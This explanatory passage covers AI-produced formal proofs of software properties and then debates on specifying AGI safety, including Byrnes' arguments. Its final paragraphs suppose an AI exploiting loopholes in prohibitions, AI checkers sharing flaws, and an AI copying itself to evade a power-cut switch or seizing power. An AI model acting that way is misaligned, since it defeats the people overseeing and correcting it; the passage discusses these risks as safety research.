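EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

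The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report. But nobody has to read them or understand how Claude found them. People need to trust only the checker, the statement that Claude proved and the model of the computer that runs the program. A huge, opaque model such as Claude can therefore help justify a strong claim about a component, as long as the deployed component is an ordinary program.

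The claims are narrow enough that a library could satisfy them while decoding every photograph as a blank square, because it would not crash. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the tests don't reach, and some apply only to versions in which Claude had already corrected bugs. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. A mistake in that model could affect all 239 results, much as a shared fault can defeat both a machine learning model and its guard.

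Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a proof covering the complete behaviour of one compiled x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so a compiler error cannot invalidate it.

Some AI-written proofs show more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method of compressing data, matches its published standard. This was possible because the standard already stated what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal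 Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

For the landing-gear warning described earlier, engineers can write the requirement in one sentence, so a large model could draft both the code and a proof that the code meets it, but they still have no such requirement for a pedestrian detector.

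### Open-ended AI

A specification is even harder to write for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work that people can. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AGI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, including detailed specifications that might run to hundreds of pages. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

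Colleagues at that firm built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and what conditions it would face. Their models predicted the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts. In tests, they compared many measurements with those predictions, because a device can pass a test for reasons its designers have misunderstood.

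Byrnes argues that this approach cannot be applied directly to an AGI that founds and runs a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business that did not yet exist, and such an AI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of. Yet Byrnes thinks the same rigour is essential. Like the spacecraft's sensor, an AGI with the opportunity to seize power would have to work the first time, and developers could not safely rehearse that situation. Byrnes does not know how to apply this rigour to an AI whose work cannot be specified in advance, and says that the field is nowhere near doing so.

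One possible answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, as a guard does. Byrnes replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed to the letter. If it could reliably follow the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. This objection is strongest for an AI with broad freedom to act. A system that only gives medical advice needs far fewer abilities, and its builders can block requests about weapons or hacking without defining good behaviour in general.

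Several readers disagreed with Byrnes or proposed partial solutions. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their language models, which grow as the models improve. Another suggested making models that succeed at narrow tasks perhaps 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. Without a deep understanding of the car, engineers can't predict how it will behave on the road from how it performed on the track.

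A third reader proposed using many AI systems to check one another, so that a small proportion of bad ones could do little harm. As with redundant programs, this works only to the extent that the systems fail independently, and copies of one model share every flaw in its weights.

The proposal closest to conventional engineering was a switch, isolated from any network, that would cut the power to the data centre running the AI. Engineers could specify, build and test such a switch without understanding the AI. They would still need a way to recognise when to use it. The switch would work only if the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere and people could manage without the services the AI was providing.
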